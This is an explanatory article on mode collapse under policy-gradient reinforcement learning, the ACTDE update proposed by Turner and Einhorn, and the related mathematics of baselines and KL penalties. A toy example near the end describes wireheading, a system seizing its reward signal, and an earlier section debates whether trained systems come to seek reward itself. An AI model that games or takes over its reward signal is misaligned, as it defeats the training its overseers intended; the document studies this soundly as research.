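# Mode collapse from the policy-gradient update, and the ACTDE alternative

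## Policy gradients, mode collapse and the worry behind the proposal

Mode collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when a trained system puts nearly all its probability on one or a few outputs. It often appears after reinforcement learning, in which a system tries an action, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023), Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn suggested that one cause may be the equation that converts rewards into changes in the system. They argued that this equation can let a single kind of rewarded event push a model towards the same output again and again, without limit. They proposed changing one term in the equation and called the result action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE.

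### Logits, rewards and advantages

Suppose a language model has to continue the words "We had a" with either "wedding" or "party". In reinforcement learning, the words so far are the state and each possible continuation is an action. The model chooses between actions using its policy, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. In this example, the policy might assign 50% to "wedding" and 50% to "party".

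The network does not produce those percentages directly. It computes a raw score for each word, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of word $a$, and the sum runs over all available words. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. For two words, equal logits give 50/50, and a gap of 1 in favour of "wedding" gives 73% against 27%. A gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. No finite gap reaches 100%, so training can keep widening the gap forever while the percentages barely change. Gaps of 5 and 10 produce almost indistinguishable output, but closing a gap of 10 requires twice as large a change in the logits.

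Training starts when the model picks a word and receives a reward, which in Turner's example is 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". The simplest method would raise the logit of the chosen word in proportion to its reward. Since both rewards are positive, either word's logit would rise whenever the model picked it, and a chance run of "party" could temporarily boost the worse word. Lambert describes this noise as a common problem of the basic method. The usual remedy is to subtract a value baseline, $v(s)$, from the reward. This baseline is the reward the system expects from the situation before acting. With the policy at 50/50, the true baseline is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75.

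What remains after the subtraction is the advantage. "Wedding" has an advantage of +0.25 and "party" one of −0.25, so the first goes up and the second goes down. In tasks that take several steps, the advantage also counts the reward still to come:

$$A(s,a) = r + \gamma\, v(s') - v(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Textbooks call the right-hand side the temporal-difference error, which is where the "TD error" in ACTDE comes from. In the one-word example nothing follows the word, and the formula shrinks to $r - v(s)$.

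A related quantity, the Q-value $q(s,a)$, is the expected reward after taking a particular action. Here the correct Q-values are 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party", whatever the policy is. The baseline is the average of these Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each word, so it changes with the policy. If the policy moves to 73/27, the baseline rises from 0.75 to about 0.87. "Wedding" is then only slightly better than the baseline, and "party" is a good deal worse.

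The policy gradient adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. In practice, this "standard update" raises the logit of the chosen action when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Subtracting a baseline makes individual updates less erratic and, as Lambert notes, doesn't change their average direction if the baseline depends only on the state. ACTDE subtracts the Q-value of the chosen action in place of $v(s)$. Because this term varies with the action, it can change where training ends up, as Turner intended.

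Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best-known version of the standard update. It divides the new probability of a chosen action by the probability the action had when the model produced the current batch of data. It stops pushing once this ratio leaves the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a word that starts a batch at 50% gets no further upward push from that batch after it passes 60%. Inside the range, PPO behaves much like any other policy-gradient method.

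The clip restrains how much a word's probability changes in each step, but it doesn't limit the total change, because the next batch starts from the new probability. Once a word's probability is above about 83%, it can't grow by a fifth, which is the clip's upper limit, so that limit no longer has any effect.

### Human feedback and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model trains on that network's scores. Lambert points out that this set-up is simpler than most reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state, the whole answer usually counts as one action, and the model gets one reward at the end. So a single choice between continuations is a less artificial model of RLHF than it may look, although the number of possible answers in practice is astronomical.

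An early example is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. They used PPO to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue short excerpts from fiction in a positive tone. For the reward, they asked people to pick the best of four continuations. After 5,000 such choices, human judges preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

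The reward was not the only thing steering that model. Ziegler and colleagues also charged it for moving away from the model it started from:

$$R_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \rho(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The first term is the learned reward for continuation $y$ of excerpt $x$. The second compares the probability that the trained policy $\pi$ gives the continuation with the probability that the original model $\rho$ gave it, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the difference is penalized. The average of the difference in brackets over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, so the second term is called the KL penalty.

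Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty because it rewards variety, keeps the policy among texts that the reward model can judge reliably, and keeps the continuations coherent and on topic. They wrote that optimizing their sentiment score without it would produce incoherent text. So the penalty works against collapse, but that was only one of its purposes. It has also become less common. Lambert reports that many developers who train reasoning models with rewards that a program can check have switched it off entirely.

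### The inescapable wedding party

The phrase "mode collapse" is older than this work on language models. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real data. The first network may learn to produce only a few of the kinds of example, or modes, in the data. In reinforcement learning, mode collapse means that a policy settles on a few outcomes although others would get as much reward, or nearly as much. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines it similarly for language models, as a focus on a small set of high-reward responses at the expense of "equally valid alternatives".

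The words "equally valid" matter because a model can lose variety without losing anything useful. Nobody needs a model to vary its answer when asked for the capital of France, but people do want poems without rhymes, which a chatbot refuses to write in one of the cases in *Generative AI mode collapse* on the website gwern.net. The running example is harder to classify because "wedding" earns more reward than "party". Whether 99.995% "wedding" is a failure or a success depends on what the two rewards are supposed to represent.

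Turner's wording comes from an anecdote in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), where the pseudonymous researcher janus collected cases of language models that gave nearly the same answer every time. Most of the cases came from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model whose training method the post at first misidentified. The anecdote came from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 paper on human preferences. While he was at OpenAI, his team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories then ended up at a wedding party whatever opening the team gave it.

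The model usually turned the plot towards a wedding by steps that made sense. In at least one case, however, it skipped the transition, ending the story with a section break and starting an unrelated one about a wedding party. The breadth of the effect struck janus. With text-davinci-002, different kinds of prompt tended to lead to different stock answers, whereas here stories ended up at a wedding from any beginning, or at least any beginning in the fiction dataset that supplied the prompts.

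The story is limited evidence because it is second-hand, janus introduces it with "It was something like this", and it includes no training settings or record of how the outputs changed over time. It is easy to believe because the components it describes match the system that Ziegler and colleagues built, though janus does not link it to their paper.

The story also doesn't show that the update equation caused the collapse. A crude sentiment scorer may rate weddings as happy with more confidence than anything else, in which case a wedding is the highest-scoring ending for every story, and any method that optimizes the score hard enough will find it. The anecdote is still a vivid example of one kind of event, a mention of a wedding, earning reward repeatedly until it crowds out the rest.

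### Reward as a chisel

Turner thought that the common textbook description of reinforcement learning, as finding behaviour that maximizes a numerical signal, misleads people about what training produces. He had written a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, and had set out his own view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) before he came to this problem. Many people would instead say that the model maximized a reward that favoured weddings too strongly, and that the cure is a better reward.

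In his essay, Turner predicts that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal itself as their main goal. He also argues that reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, or in his phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He holds that reward should not be read as a statement of how good an outcome is.

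Turner illustrates this with a machine that learns to put away trash. A trainer presses a button whenever a piece of trash lands in the can. Each press strengthens whatever was active in the network just before, presumably the parts that recognize trash and steer towards it. This process need not create a desire for button presses. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that the machine must want.

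He argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce reward-seekers, just as evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that reliably comes with it. If the machine is rewarded only for reaching the one red object in the room, training favours a liking for red objects as much as a liking for reward.

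The first claim remains in dispute. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* cites the writer gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner grants that some methods provably converge on the reward-maximizing policy, but objects that the proofs require more exploration than any real machine could survive. In September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, that work without a model of their environment. This restriction may not be enough, since a network trained by such a method could develop an internal reward-seeking procedure.

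The argument about mode collapse does not depend on the prediction. It depends on the second claim, that a reward acts on a network by changing it, which is hard to deny as a description of the mechanism. The inference from how reward works to how engineers should use it is contestable. An engineer could accept the description of reward as a chisel and still choose rewards of 1 and 0.5 to mark "wedding" as the better word. For that engineer, a policy that always outputs "wedding" has learned what the rewards were meant to teach, and the ever-growing logit gap is a harmless by-product of approaching certainty.

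Turner treats the same rewards as specifying how much to change the network. In his view, the network learns nothing from the thousandth "wedding" that it hadn't learned from the first few, but the standard update may keep reinforcing it. The total change then depends on how often the event came up during training, and is no longer limited by the modest difference between 1 and 0.5. He wanted any one situation to provide a finite amount of updating. He also speculated, without offering evidence, that a network which keeps its variety might keep a wider range of internal motives, with a better chance that some of them involve caring about people.

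### The 2023 proposal

Turner devised the modified equation, worked out the toy examples and wrote most of the text. Einhorn wrote the code and tested both PPO and ACTDE on a small prisoner's dilemma and on text adventure games. Turner drafted his part in the autumn of 2022, and the two published the piece on 19 June 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research. By then, Turner thought RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had when he wrote the draft, but he stood by the theoretical analysis under its stated assumptions.

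Under the standard update, one kind of event can update a network arbitrarily many times, so a small difference in reward may lead to an unlimited difference between logits. If the update subtracts the Q-value of the chosen action, the updates shrink toward zero as the system learns to predict the reward, and in a simple setting the policy stops changing at a fixed distance from where it began. Turner and Einhorn hoped that this would soften the effects of badly chosen rewards and perhaps reduce the need for a KL penalty. They described their results beyond the simplest setting as mixed.

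## A choice between two words under the standard update

Turner and Einhorn used the example of a choice between "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, and "party", which earns 0.5. The policy starts at 50/50 and the value estimate at 0. In each episode, the model samples a word and adds the advantage to that word's logit. The value estimate then moves towards the reward by a fraction of the difference, called the learning rate. They set this rate to 1, so the estimate always jumps to the last reward. They followed one possible run for four episodes. In the table, the gap is the logit of "wedding" minus the logit of "party".

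| Episode | Word | Reward | Value estimate before | Advantage | Gap after | Probability of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 4 | wedding | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 2 | 88% |

From the second episode on, picking the same word twice in a row changes nothing, because the reward equals the estimate. Switching from "wedding" to "party" lowers the logit of "party" by 0.5, and switching back raises the logit of "wedding" by 0.5. Either switch widens the gap between the two logits by 0.5, and no update narrows it. If the gap stopped at some finite value, "party" would keep a fixed chance of being picked, so it would eventually be picked again and the gap would grow. The gap therefore passes every finite value, and the probability of "wedding" tends to 1.

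### Why the authors call this a failure

Turner and Einhorn expected people to reply that "wedding" is the better word and the model is right to settle on it. They gave three reasons for disagreeing, two of which rest on Turner's view of reward as a chisel. In that view, any one situation should supply only a finite amount of updating, and these two reasons will persuade only someone who already shares it.

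The remaining reason should worry ordinary engineers too, because the update can make the model miss a higher reward. Suppose the trainers want the model to talk about parties at Chuck-E-Cheese, a chain of children's pizza restaurants, and give a reward of 2 for "We had a party at Chuck-E-Cheese". The model must choose "party" to produce that sentence. If fewer than a third of its "party" sentences name the restaurant, the average reward for "party" is less than 1, and the update shifts probability towards "wedding". The model is then less likely to find the reward of 2. Turner and Einhorn write that PPO "actively updates against actions which aren't known to beat" the current value, and so penalizes exploration.

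### Does the value estimate cause the collapse?

The post attributes the collapse to the advantage, which "can oscillate forever" as the value estimate jumps between 1 and 0.5. Oliver Sourbut, a doctoral student in AI at Oxford, disagreed in the comments (collected with the replies in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*). He called the oscillation a standard textbook point and attributed it to the learning rate, since for any constant rate one can construct a case in which the estimate never settles. He wrote that the definition of the advantage is sound and that an oscillating estimate does not make a policy collapse. Turner replied that ACTDE converges with the same constant learning rate, so he would still say that the oscillation caused the collapse in his example.

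A short calculation settles this. Let $p$ be the probability of "wedding", and suppose the value estimate is perfect, so that it equals the true average reward, $0.5 + 0.5p$. "Wedding" then has an advantage of $\tfrac12(1-p)$ and comes up with probability $p$. "Party" has an advantage of $-\tfrac12 p$ and comes up with probability $1-p$, and lowering its logit widens the gap. The expected growth of the gap in one episode is

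$$p\cdot\tfrac12(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot\tfrac12\,p = p(1-p)$$

With the jumping estimate, the gap grows by 0.5 whenever the model switches words. "Wedding" followed by "party" has a probability of about $p(1-p)$, as does the reverse, so the expected growth is again $p(1-p)$. This is exact only to first order in the step size, because $p$ shifts slightly between episodes. Estimates with a learning rate between 0 and 1 behave the same way. An estimate that is too high by $\delta$ changes the expected growth by $\delta(1-2p)$, so errors that average to zero cancel out.

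The policy therefore collapses even with a perfect value estimate, and at the same rate. In Turner's run, as he says, every change after the first episode happens through a jump in the estimate. Without the jumps, the same total growth comes in smaller, steadier steps. His comparison with ACTDE cannot rule this out, because ACTDE both removes the oscillation and subtracts a term that depends on the chosen word.

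The growth comes from the goal of maximizing expected reward. The rule in the example is a simplification, since the real policy gradient also moves the logit of the word the model didn't pick. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient for a single choice:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - \mathbb{E}[r]\bigr)$$

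Here $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the true average reward under the current policy. The formula gives $\tfrac12 p(1-p)$ for "wedding" and $-\tfrac12 p(1-p)$ for "party", so at a step size of 1 the gap again grows by $p(1-p)$. The formula contains no value estimate that could oscillate. It also never reaches zero while "party" has any probability left, so training never settles at a finite gap. Sinha and colleagues likewise trace collapse to the expected-reward objective.

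*Small steps no more* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, analyses the policy gradient with sampled actions, noisy rewards and no baseline, so the algorithm does not estimate any values. If two actions have different average rewards, the probability of the better one still tends to 1 with certainty, whatever constant step size the trainer picks.

### How fast the gap grows

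The growth is endless but very slow. Write $g$ for the gap and $t$ for the number of episodes. Once $g$ is fairly large, $p(1-p)$ is close to $e^{-g}$, so

$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx e^{-g}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad g \approx \ln t$$

At a step size of 1, the gap is about 4.5 after a hundred episodes, 6.9 after a thousand and 13.8 after a million. A single run with steps this large may end a unit or so away from these figures. Doubling the gap from 13.8 would take about a trillion episodes.

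The growth slows because, once "wedding" dominates, the gap widens only in proportion to the probability of "party", which falls to roughly $1/t$ after $t$ episodes. In a million episodes, the model picks "party" only about 15 times. Mei and colleagues proved that this pace is general. With exact gradients, the shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and their lower bound rules out a faster rate.

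Turner and Einhorn are right that a small difference in reward can produce an unlimited difference in logits, but only as the number of episodes goes to infinity. A reward difference of 0.05 instead of 0.5 would take about ten times as many episodes to produce the same logit difference. The output suffers early, though, since "party" has a probability of only 0.1% after a thousand episodes.

In a footnote, Turner suggested that a fixed learning rate below 1 would not stop the endless growth but that a decaying one probably would. The calculation supports only the first claim. If the learning rate of the value estimate decays, the estimate settles on the average reward, which gives the same $p(1-p)$. In the simplified update, decay can even speed up the growth, because an average over all past rewards is slightly below the current average and leaves "wedding" with a larger advantage.

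Shrinking the policy's own steps can stop the growth if they shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. The policy then stops wherever it is when the steps become negligible. Changing the goal gives a more sensible stopping point. Mei and colleagues also studied a policy that earns a bonus of $\tau$ times its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. The best policy under that goal is the softmax of the rewards divided by $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 1, "wedding" ends at 62% and the gap at 0.5, which is also where ACTDE stops in this example.

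### What a baseline can change

The baseline still matters. It doesn't change the average direction of the policy gradient, but training follows individual samples, and each sample changes what the model will try next. In the simplified update without a baseline, "wedding" gains 1 each time the model picks it, and "party" gains 0.5. The expected growth of the gap becomes $1.5p - 0.5$, which no longer fades as $p$ approaches 1, so the gap grows in proportion to the number of episodes rather than to its logarithm. The expected growth is also negative when $p$ is below a third. In 31% of runs, the model picks "party" in both of the first two episodes, which puts the gap at −1. The expected drift then favours the worse word, and some of those runs never return to favouring "wedding".

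Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this effect systematically. Most of their results concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, so that rare actions get large updates. They gave a model a choice between rewards of 1 and 0 and fixed the baseline at −1, so that either action counted as better than expected. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the action that earned nothing. They call this behaviour "committal", meaning that the model reinforces whatever it has just done and so becomes likely to do it again.

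To rule out noise as the explanation, they took the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates and shifted it up or down by the same amount, which makes the updates equally noisy in both cases. In a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, where the best action started with a probability below 1%, some runs with the low baseline ended on the 0.7 action, while every run with the high baseline found the best one. With a high baseline, most rewards fall below the baseline, so the update usually lowers the probability of the action just tried and raises the probability of the others. They found the same pattern in a maze of four rooms, where policies with low baselines lost their variety sooner and got stuck more often.

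These results support Turner and Einhorn on one point: the term subtracted from the reward can determine how early a policy commits, and to which action. They count against the claim that the usual value baseline causes mode collapse. In the same three-way choice, every run with the value function as its baseline reached the best action, though some took a long time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why the value baseline slows commitment in this setting. Without a baseline, the natural policy gradient can raise an action's logit by a constant amount every time the model picks that action. The other actions then lose probability exponentially, and there is a positive chance that the model never tries them again. With the true value subtracted, the advantage of a dominant action shrinks towards zero. Its logit then grows only like $\ln t$,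 and the other actions together keep a probability of at least about $1/t$. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without bound, so the model eventually tries something else.

Their proof assumes a perfect value baseline, and they left open the effect of estimated baselines. An estimate that jumps to the last reward is very far from perfect. It doesn't change the expected growth in the two-word case, but with more actions it could plausibly push a policy towards an early mistake.

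Recent work on language models also offers some support. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and gave two of three runs an entropy bonus for the first 500 steps. The bonus raised entropy while it lasted, but after another 500 steps without it, those runs did no better than the third. They then changed the advantage by giving each problem a fixed total reward, shared among the correct answers in the model's samples, so the push towards correct answers weakens as they become common. This raised scores by up to 12.5 points on one competition set and 10 on two others, so the construction of the advantage evidently affects where training stalls. But entropy often fell while accuracy rose, so the study gives no reason to expect more varied output.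 For right-or-wrong rewards, the new advantage also follows the gradient of a different objective, one with diminishing returns.

### The exploration objection

Sourbut thought exploration in general was more to blame than PPO or its advantage. A policy that learns only from what it has tried can settle on an action before it has tried enough. Another comment under the post cites the classic condition for avoiding this, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", which requires a learner to keep trying every action forever while its policy gradually becomes greedy. The commenter describes entropy bonuses, occasional random actions and rewards for curiosity as rough ways of encouraging enough exploration.

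This fits the Chuck-E-Cheese case well. Mei and colleagues tested a close analogue with exact gradients and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The worst action started at 94% in both runs. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When those two starting probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it. In a harder simulation with 20 actions and noisy rewards, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* reports an escape only after about 8 million steps, even with a value baseline.

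Both policies did escape. *Small steps no more* proves that the plain policy gradient eventually finds the best of any finite number of actions, if no two have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies whose logits are weighted sums of an action's features, under conditions on those features. Neither proof covers a large neural network, and convergence can take a very long time. For tasks with many steps, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes cases in which the method needs exponentially many updates or more to get reasonably close to the best policy. Turner and Einhorn's more limited claim, that the system "may never get there during training", is correct.

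A lack of exploration does not explain the collapse in the two-word case, however. The model can produce both words from the start and, as *Small steps no more* proves for the plain policy gradient, keeps picking both forever, though it picks "party" less and less often. It therefore meets the classic condition, whose "greedy in the limit" part requires this collapse. More exploration would only give the model more evidence that "wedding" earns more.

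The remaining disagreement is about whether that end point is bad. Sourbut argued that once we know with confidence what is best, we should choose it almost every time, and gave the example of choosing between ice cream and a slap in the face. A policy that still occasionally chooses the slap will keep losing reward. In the two-word example, a policy that stayed at 62% "wedding" would lose about 0.19 of reward per episode, or 189,000 over a million episodes, while the standard update would lose about 7 in total.

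Turner repeated the chisel view and added that an AI shaped by reward may then judge for itself what is best. He thought "we don't need to infinitely reinforce a line of reasoning" to get an AI that reasons correctly. The arithmetic doesn't settle that question, but the gap between the two words had already reached half of its million-episode value of 13.8 logits after the first thousand episodes.

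## The proposed update in the same choice and in a prisoner's dilemma

Under the standard update, the gap between "wedding" and "party" never stops growing. Turner and Einhorn's alternative, ACTDE, changes only the last term of the advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = r + \gamma\, v(s') - q(s,a)$$

Turner wanted the update to resemble a reward prediction error. The system has already picked a word by the time the reward arrives, so he thought the prediction should be for that word rather than an average over all the words it might have picked.

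When each episode is a single word, the formula reduces to $r - q(a)$. The table shows the four episodes from the earlier example with this update. Both Q-values start at 0, and each changes to the latest reward for its word.

| Episode | Word | Reward | Q-value before | ACTDE | Gap after | Probability of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
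| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 4 | wedding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |

In episode 2, the standard update lowered the logit of "party", but ACTDE raises it, because the reward of 0.5 is more than the 0 predicted for "party". Once each word has been sampled, both predictions are exact and the logits stop changing. The probability of "wedding" stays at $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62% (the post gives .63). "Party" keeps the other 38%, so the model continues to produce sentences about parties and still has a fair chance of finding the higher reward for Chuck-E-Cheese.

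### Why the updates run out

Let $\eta$ be the step size of the policy and $\alpha$ the learning rate of the Q-values. Each time the model picks word $a$ and receives reward $r$, the logit rises by $\eta(r-q_a)$ and the Q-value by $\alpha(r-q_a)$. The same error drives both, so every change in the logit is $\eta/\alpha$ times the change in the Q-value. Adding up all the changes since the start of training gives

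$$z_a - z_a^{0} = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}\,(q_a - q_a^{0}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left[\frac{\eta}{\alpha}\,(q_a - q_a^{0})\right]$$

where the zeros mark starting values. This is true after every episode, in whatever order the words came up. If a word always earns the same reward, its Q-value closes in on that reward, and the logit stops with it. A thousand more weddings add nothing. If the reward is noisy and $\alpha$ is constant, the Q-value keeps fluctuating and the policy fluctuates too, but neither drifts off without limit.

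Turner hadn't analysed tasks with several steps, and thought unlimited updating might still be possible there. The same sum rules it out for a system that stores a separate number for every state and action. The target $r + \gamma v(s')$ replaces $r$ in both updates. With bounded rewards and a discount below 1, the predictions stay bounded, so the logits do too. This argument requires the policy and the Q-values to learn from the same error.

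With this formula, the result also depends on the initial Q-values. If they are accurate, the policy never changes, however large the rewards are, so training the Q-values first to get a smoother run would stop the policy from learning. If they start at 1 for "wedding" and 0 for "party", the update reinforces only "party", the worse word, and its probability ends at 62%.

In a language model, a network has to predict the reward of texts the model has never produced, and the amount of reinforcement depends on how well those predictions generalize. Turner and Einhorn give the example of a model that earns a high reward for mentioning barns. The network can quickly learn to predict the reward for "I went to the barn", and that sentence then brings no more reinforcement. But if the model finds many other ways of mentioning barns, each can still bring more reinforcement if the network doesn't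 predict its reward.

A commenter on the post asked whether ACTDE amounts to training a network to predict rewards and sampling from the softmax of its predictions. Turner agreed that it does for a table of separate numbers with a uniform starting policy. He was less sure about neural networks, and noted that in RLHF the starting policy is a pretrained model, which is far from uniform.

### The same end point as a KL penalty

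The limit of ACTDE is a familiar distribution. Suppose a trainer maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. At the optimum, the quantity $r(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$ must be the same for every action, since otherwise moving a little probability from an action with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Solving for the policy gives

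$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as the base policy "exponentially tilted" by the reward. If all the Q-values start equal, ACTDE ends at exactly this policy, with β equal to $\alpha/\eta$. With a uniform starting policy, the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which is why the bonus in the earlier example also stopped at 62%.

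The exponential is never zero, so every action that the starting policy could take keeps some probability. This is the consequence that interested Turner, and Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) present it as a guarantee against mode collapse in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. But they also note that the policy concentrates on the best actions as β approaches 0, and a probability above zero may still be far too small to matter. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that a weak KL penalty can even make a collapsed policy the goal of training. ACTDE would share that goal because it uses the same formula.

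The match supports Turner and Einhorn's hope that ACTDE could do some of what a KL penalty does. It also makes the proposal look less radical, since trainers could already reach the same policy by adding a penalty to the standard update.

The two methods respond differently, though, when other training changes the policy. Suppose that training on other prompts pushes the logit gap between "wedding" and "party" from 0.5 to 3. With a KL penalty, further training on this prompt brings the gap back to 0.5. With ACTDE and accurate Q-values, every error is zero whatever the policy is, so the gap stays at 3. ACTDE reaches the right policy only because the logits and the Q-values have changed together since the start of training.

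### What the simplified rule leaves out

The true softmax gradient also moves the other word's logit, and it changes the gap by twice the error times the probability of the word the model did not pick.

That makes the equality with the KL-penalty optimum only approximate. With $\eta = \alpha = 1$ and equal logits again, the gap goes to 1 if "wedding" comes first, as before. The first "party" then has an error of 0.5, and "wedding" has a probability of 73%, so the gap shrinks by 0.73 and "wedding" ends with a probability of 57%. If "party" comes first, the gap goes to −0.5, the first "wedding" raises it by 1.24, and "wedding" ends with a probability of 68%. The total update is still finite, but the end point now depends on which word the model tried first, and no later episode corrects this because both predictions are already exact.

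Other researchers had subtracted action-dependent terms before, for a different purpose. They wanted to make individual updates less noisy without changing the policy that training leads to. For a single choice, their estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g = \bigl(r - \phi(s,a)\bigr)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) \;+\; \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[\phi(s,a)\bigr]$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the action-dependent baseline. The last term cancels the shift that such a baseline causes in the average gradient. Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Prop*, used this approach to train simulated robots from fewer samples. Their baseline was a linear approximation to a learned Q-function, so they could compute the correction exactly.

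ACTDE sets $\phi$ to the Q-value and drops the correction. If the Q-values are accurate, the first term averages to zero and the correction contains the whole policy gradient. So ACTDE, by design, stops pushing the policy towards higher reward once its Q-values are accurate.

The earlier work also shows the need for careful implementation. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju, Gu and colleagues (2018) found that learned action-dependent baselines reduced noise hardly more than ordinary ones on standard robot-control tasks. They traced *Q-Prop*'s gains to its code, which rescaled the first term of the formula but not the correction, changing the direction of the average update. When they rescaled both, the method did no better than TRPO, an older relative of PPO.

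Tucker and colleagues also warned against fitting a flexible baseline to a batch of data and then using it to compute the policy update from the same batch. A powerful enough network can memorize the rewards and reduce the learning signal to zero. In ACTDE, by contrast, training is meant to end when this signal vanishes. But if the Q-network memorizes the rewards before the policy has changed, training would end too early.

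### Larger rewards

Rewards of 1 and 0.5 are a favorable example for ACTDE, because a difference of half a logit leaves plenty of variety. Turner and Einhorn also discuss rewards of 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies. The standard update eventually makes cookies almost certain, while ACTDE settles at 27% pizza and 73% cookies. They consider ACTDE's result more reasonable for such a small difference in reward.

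Reaching the limit could take many episodes. With Q-values starting at 0 and both rates at 1, a model that tries pizza first adds 10 to pizza's logit. Cookies then have a probability of about 0.005%, so the model needs about 22,000 episodes on average before it tries them. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the limit, but it can considerably change how the policy develops on the way there. Turner guessed this in an appendix, where he asked whether raising every reward encourages "temporary mode collapse".

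The post's other example is wireheading, in which a system gets reward by taking over the reward signal instead of doing its task. Eating pizza earns 10, wireheading earns 100, and the policy starts at 1% pizza. The post gives the final policy as .02% pizza and 99.98% wireheading, but its own formula makes pizza far less likely. The rewards differ by 90 logits, and $e^{-90}$ is below $10^{-39}$ even before counting the 1% start. A figure of .02% would need a gap of only about 8.5 logits. The post is right that ACTDE keeps the gap finite here, but no one would be able to distinguish that policy from a collapsed one in any training run.

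A commenter under the post raised the opposite problem, that some acts should never happen. In one example, a robot earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a human coworker. If the two acts start out equally likely, the softmax of those rewards gives the dangerous act a probability of about 1 in 24,000. A robot that shelved a thousand boxes a day would put someone at risk about once a month. The standard update would keep lowering the probability of the dangerous act.

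A trainer could set the penalty at −20, which brings the risk to about 1 in 500 million. But the trainer would then have to choose each reward with its final probability in mind, which undermines the hope that ACTDE would make badly chosen rewards less harmful. Changing $\eta/\alpha$ doesn't remove the difficulty. At a ratio of 0.1, pizza would end up with a probability of about 0.01% against wireheading if the two started out equally likely, which is close to the figure in the post, but the robot would choose the dangerous act 27% of the time.

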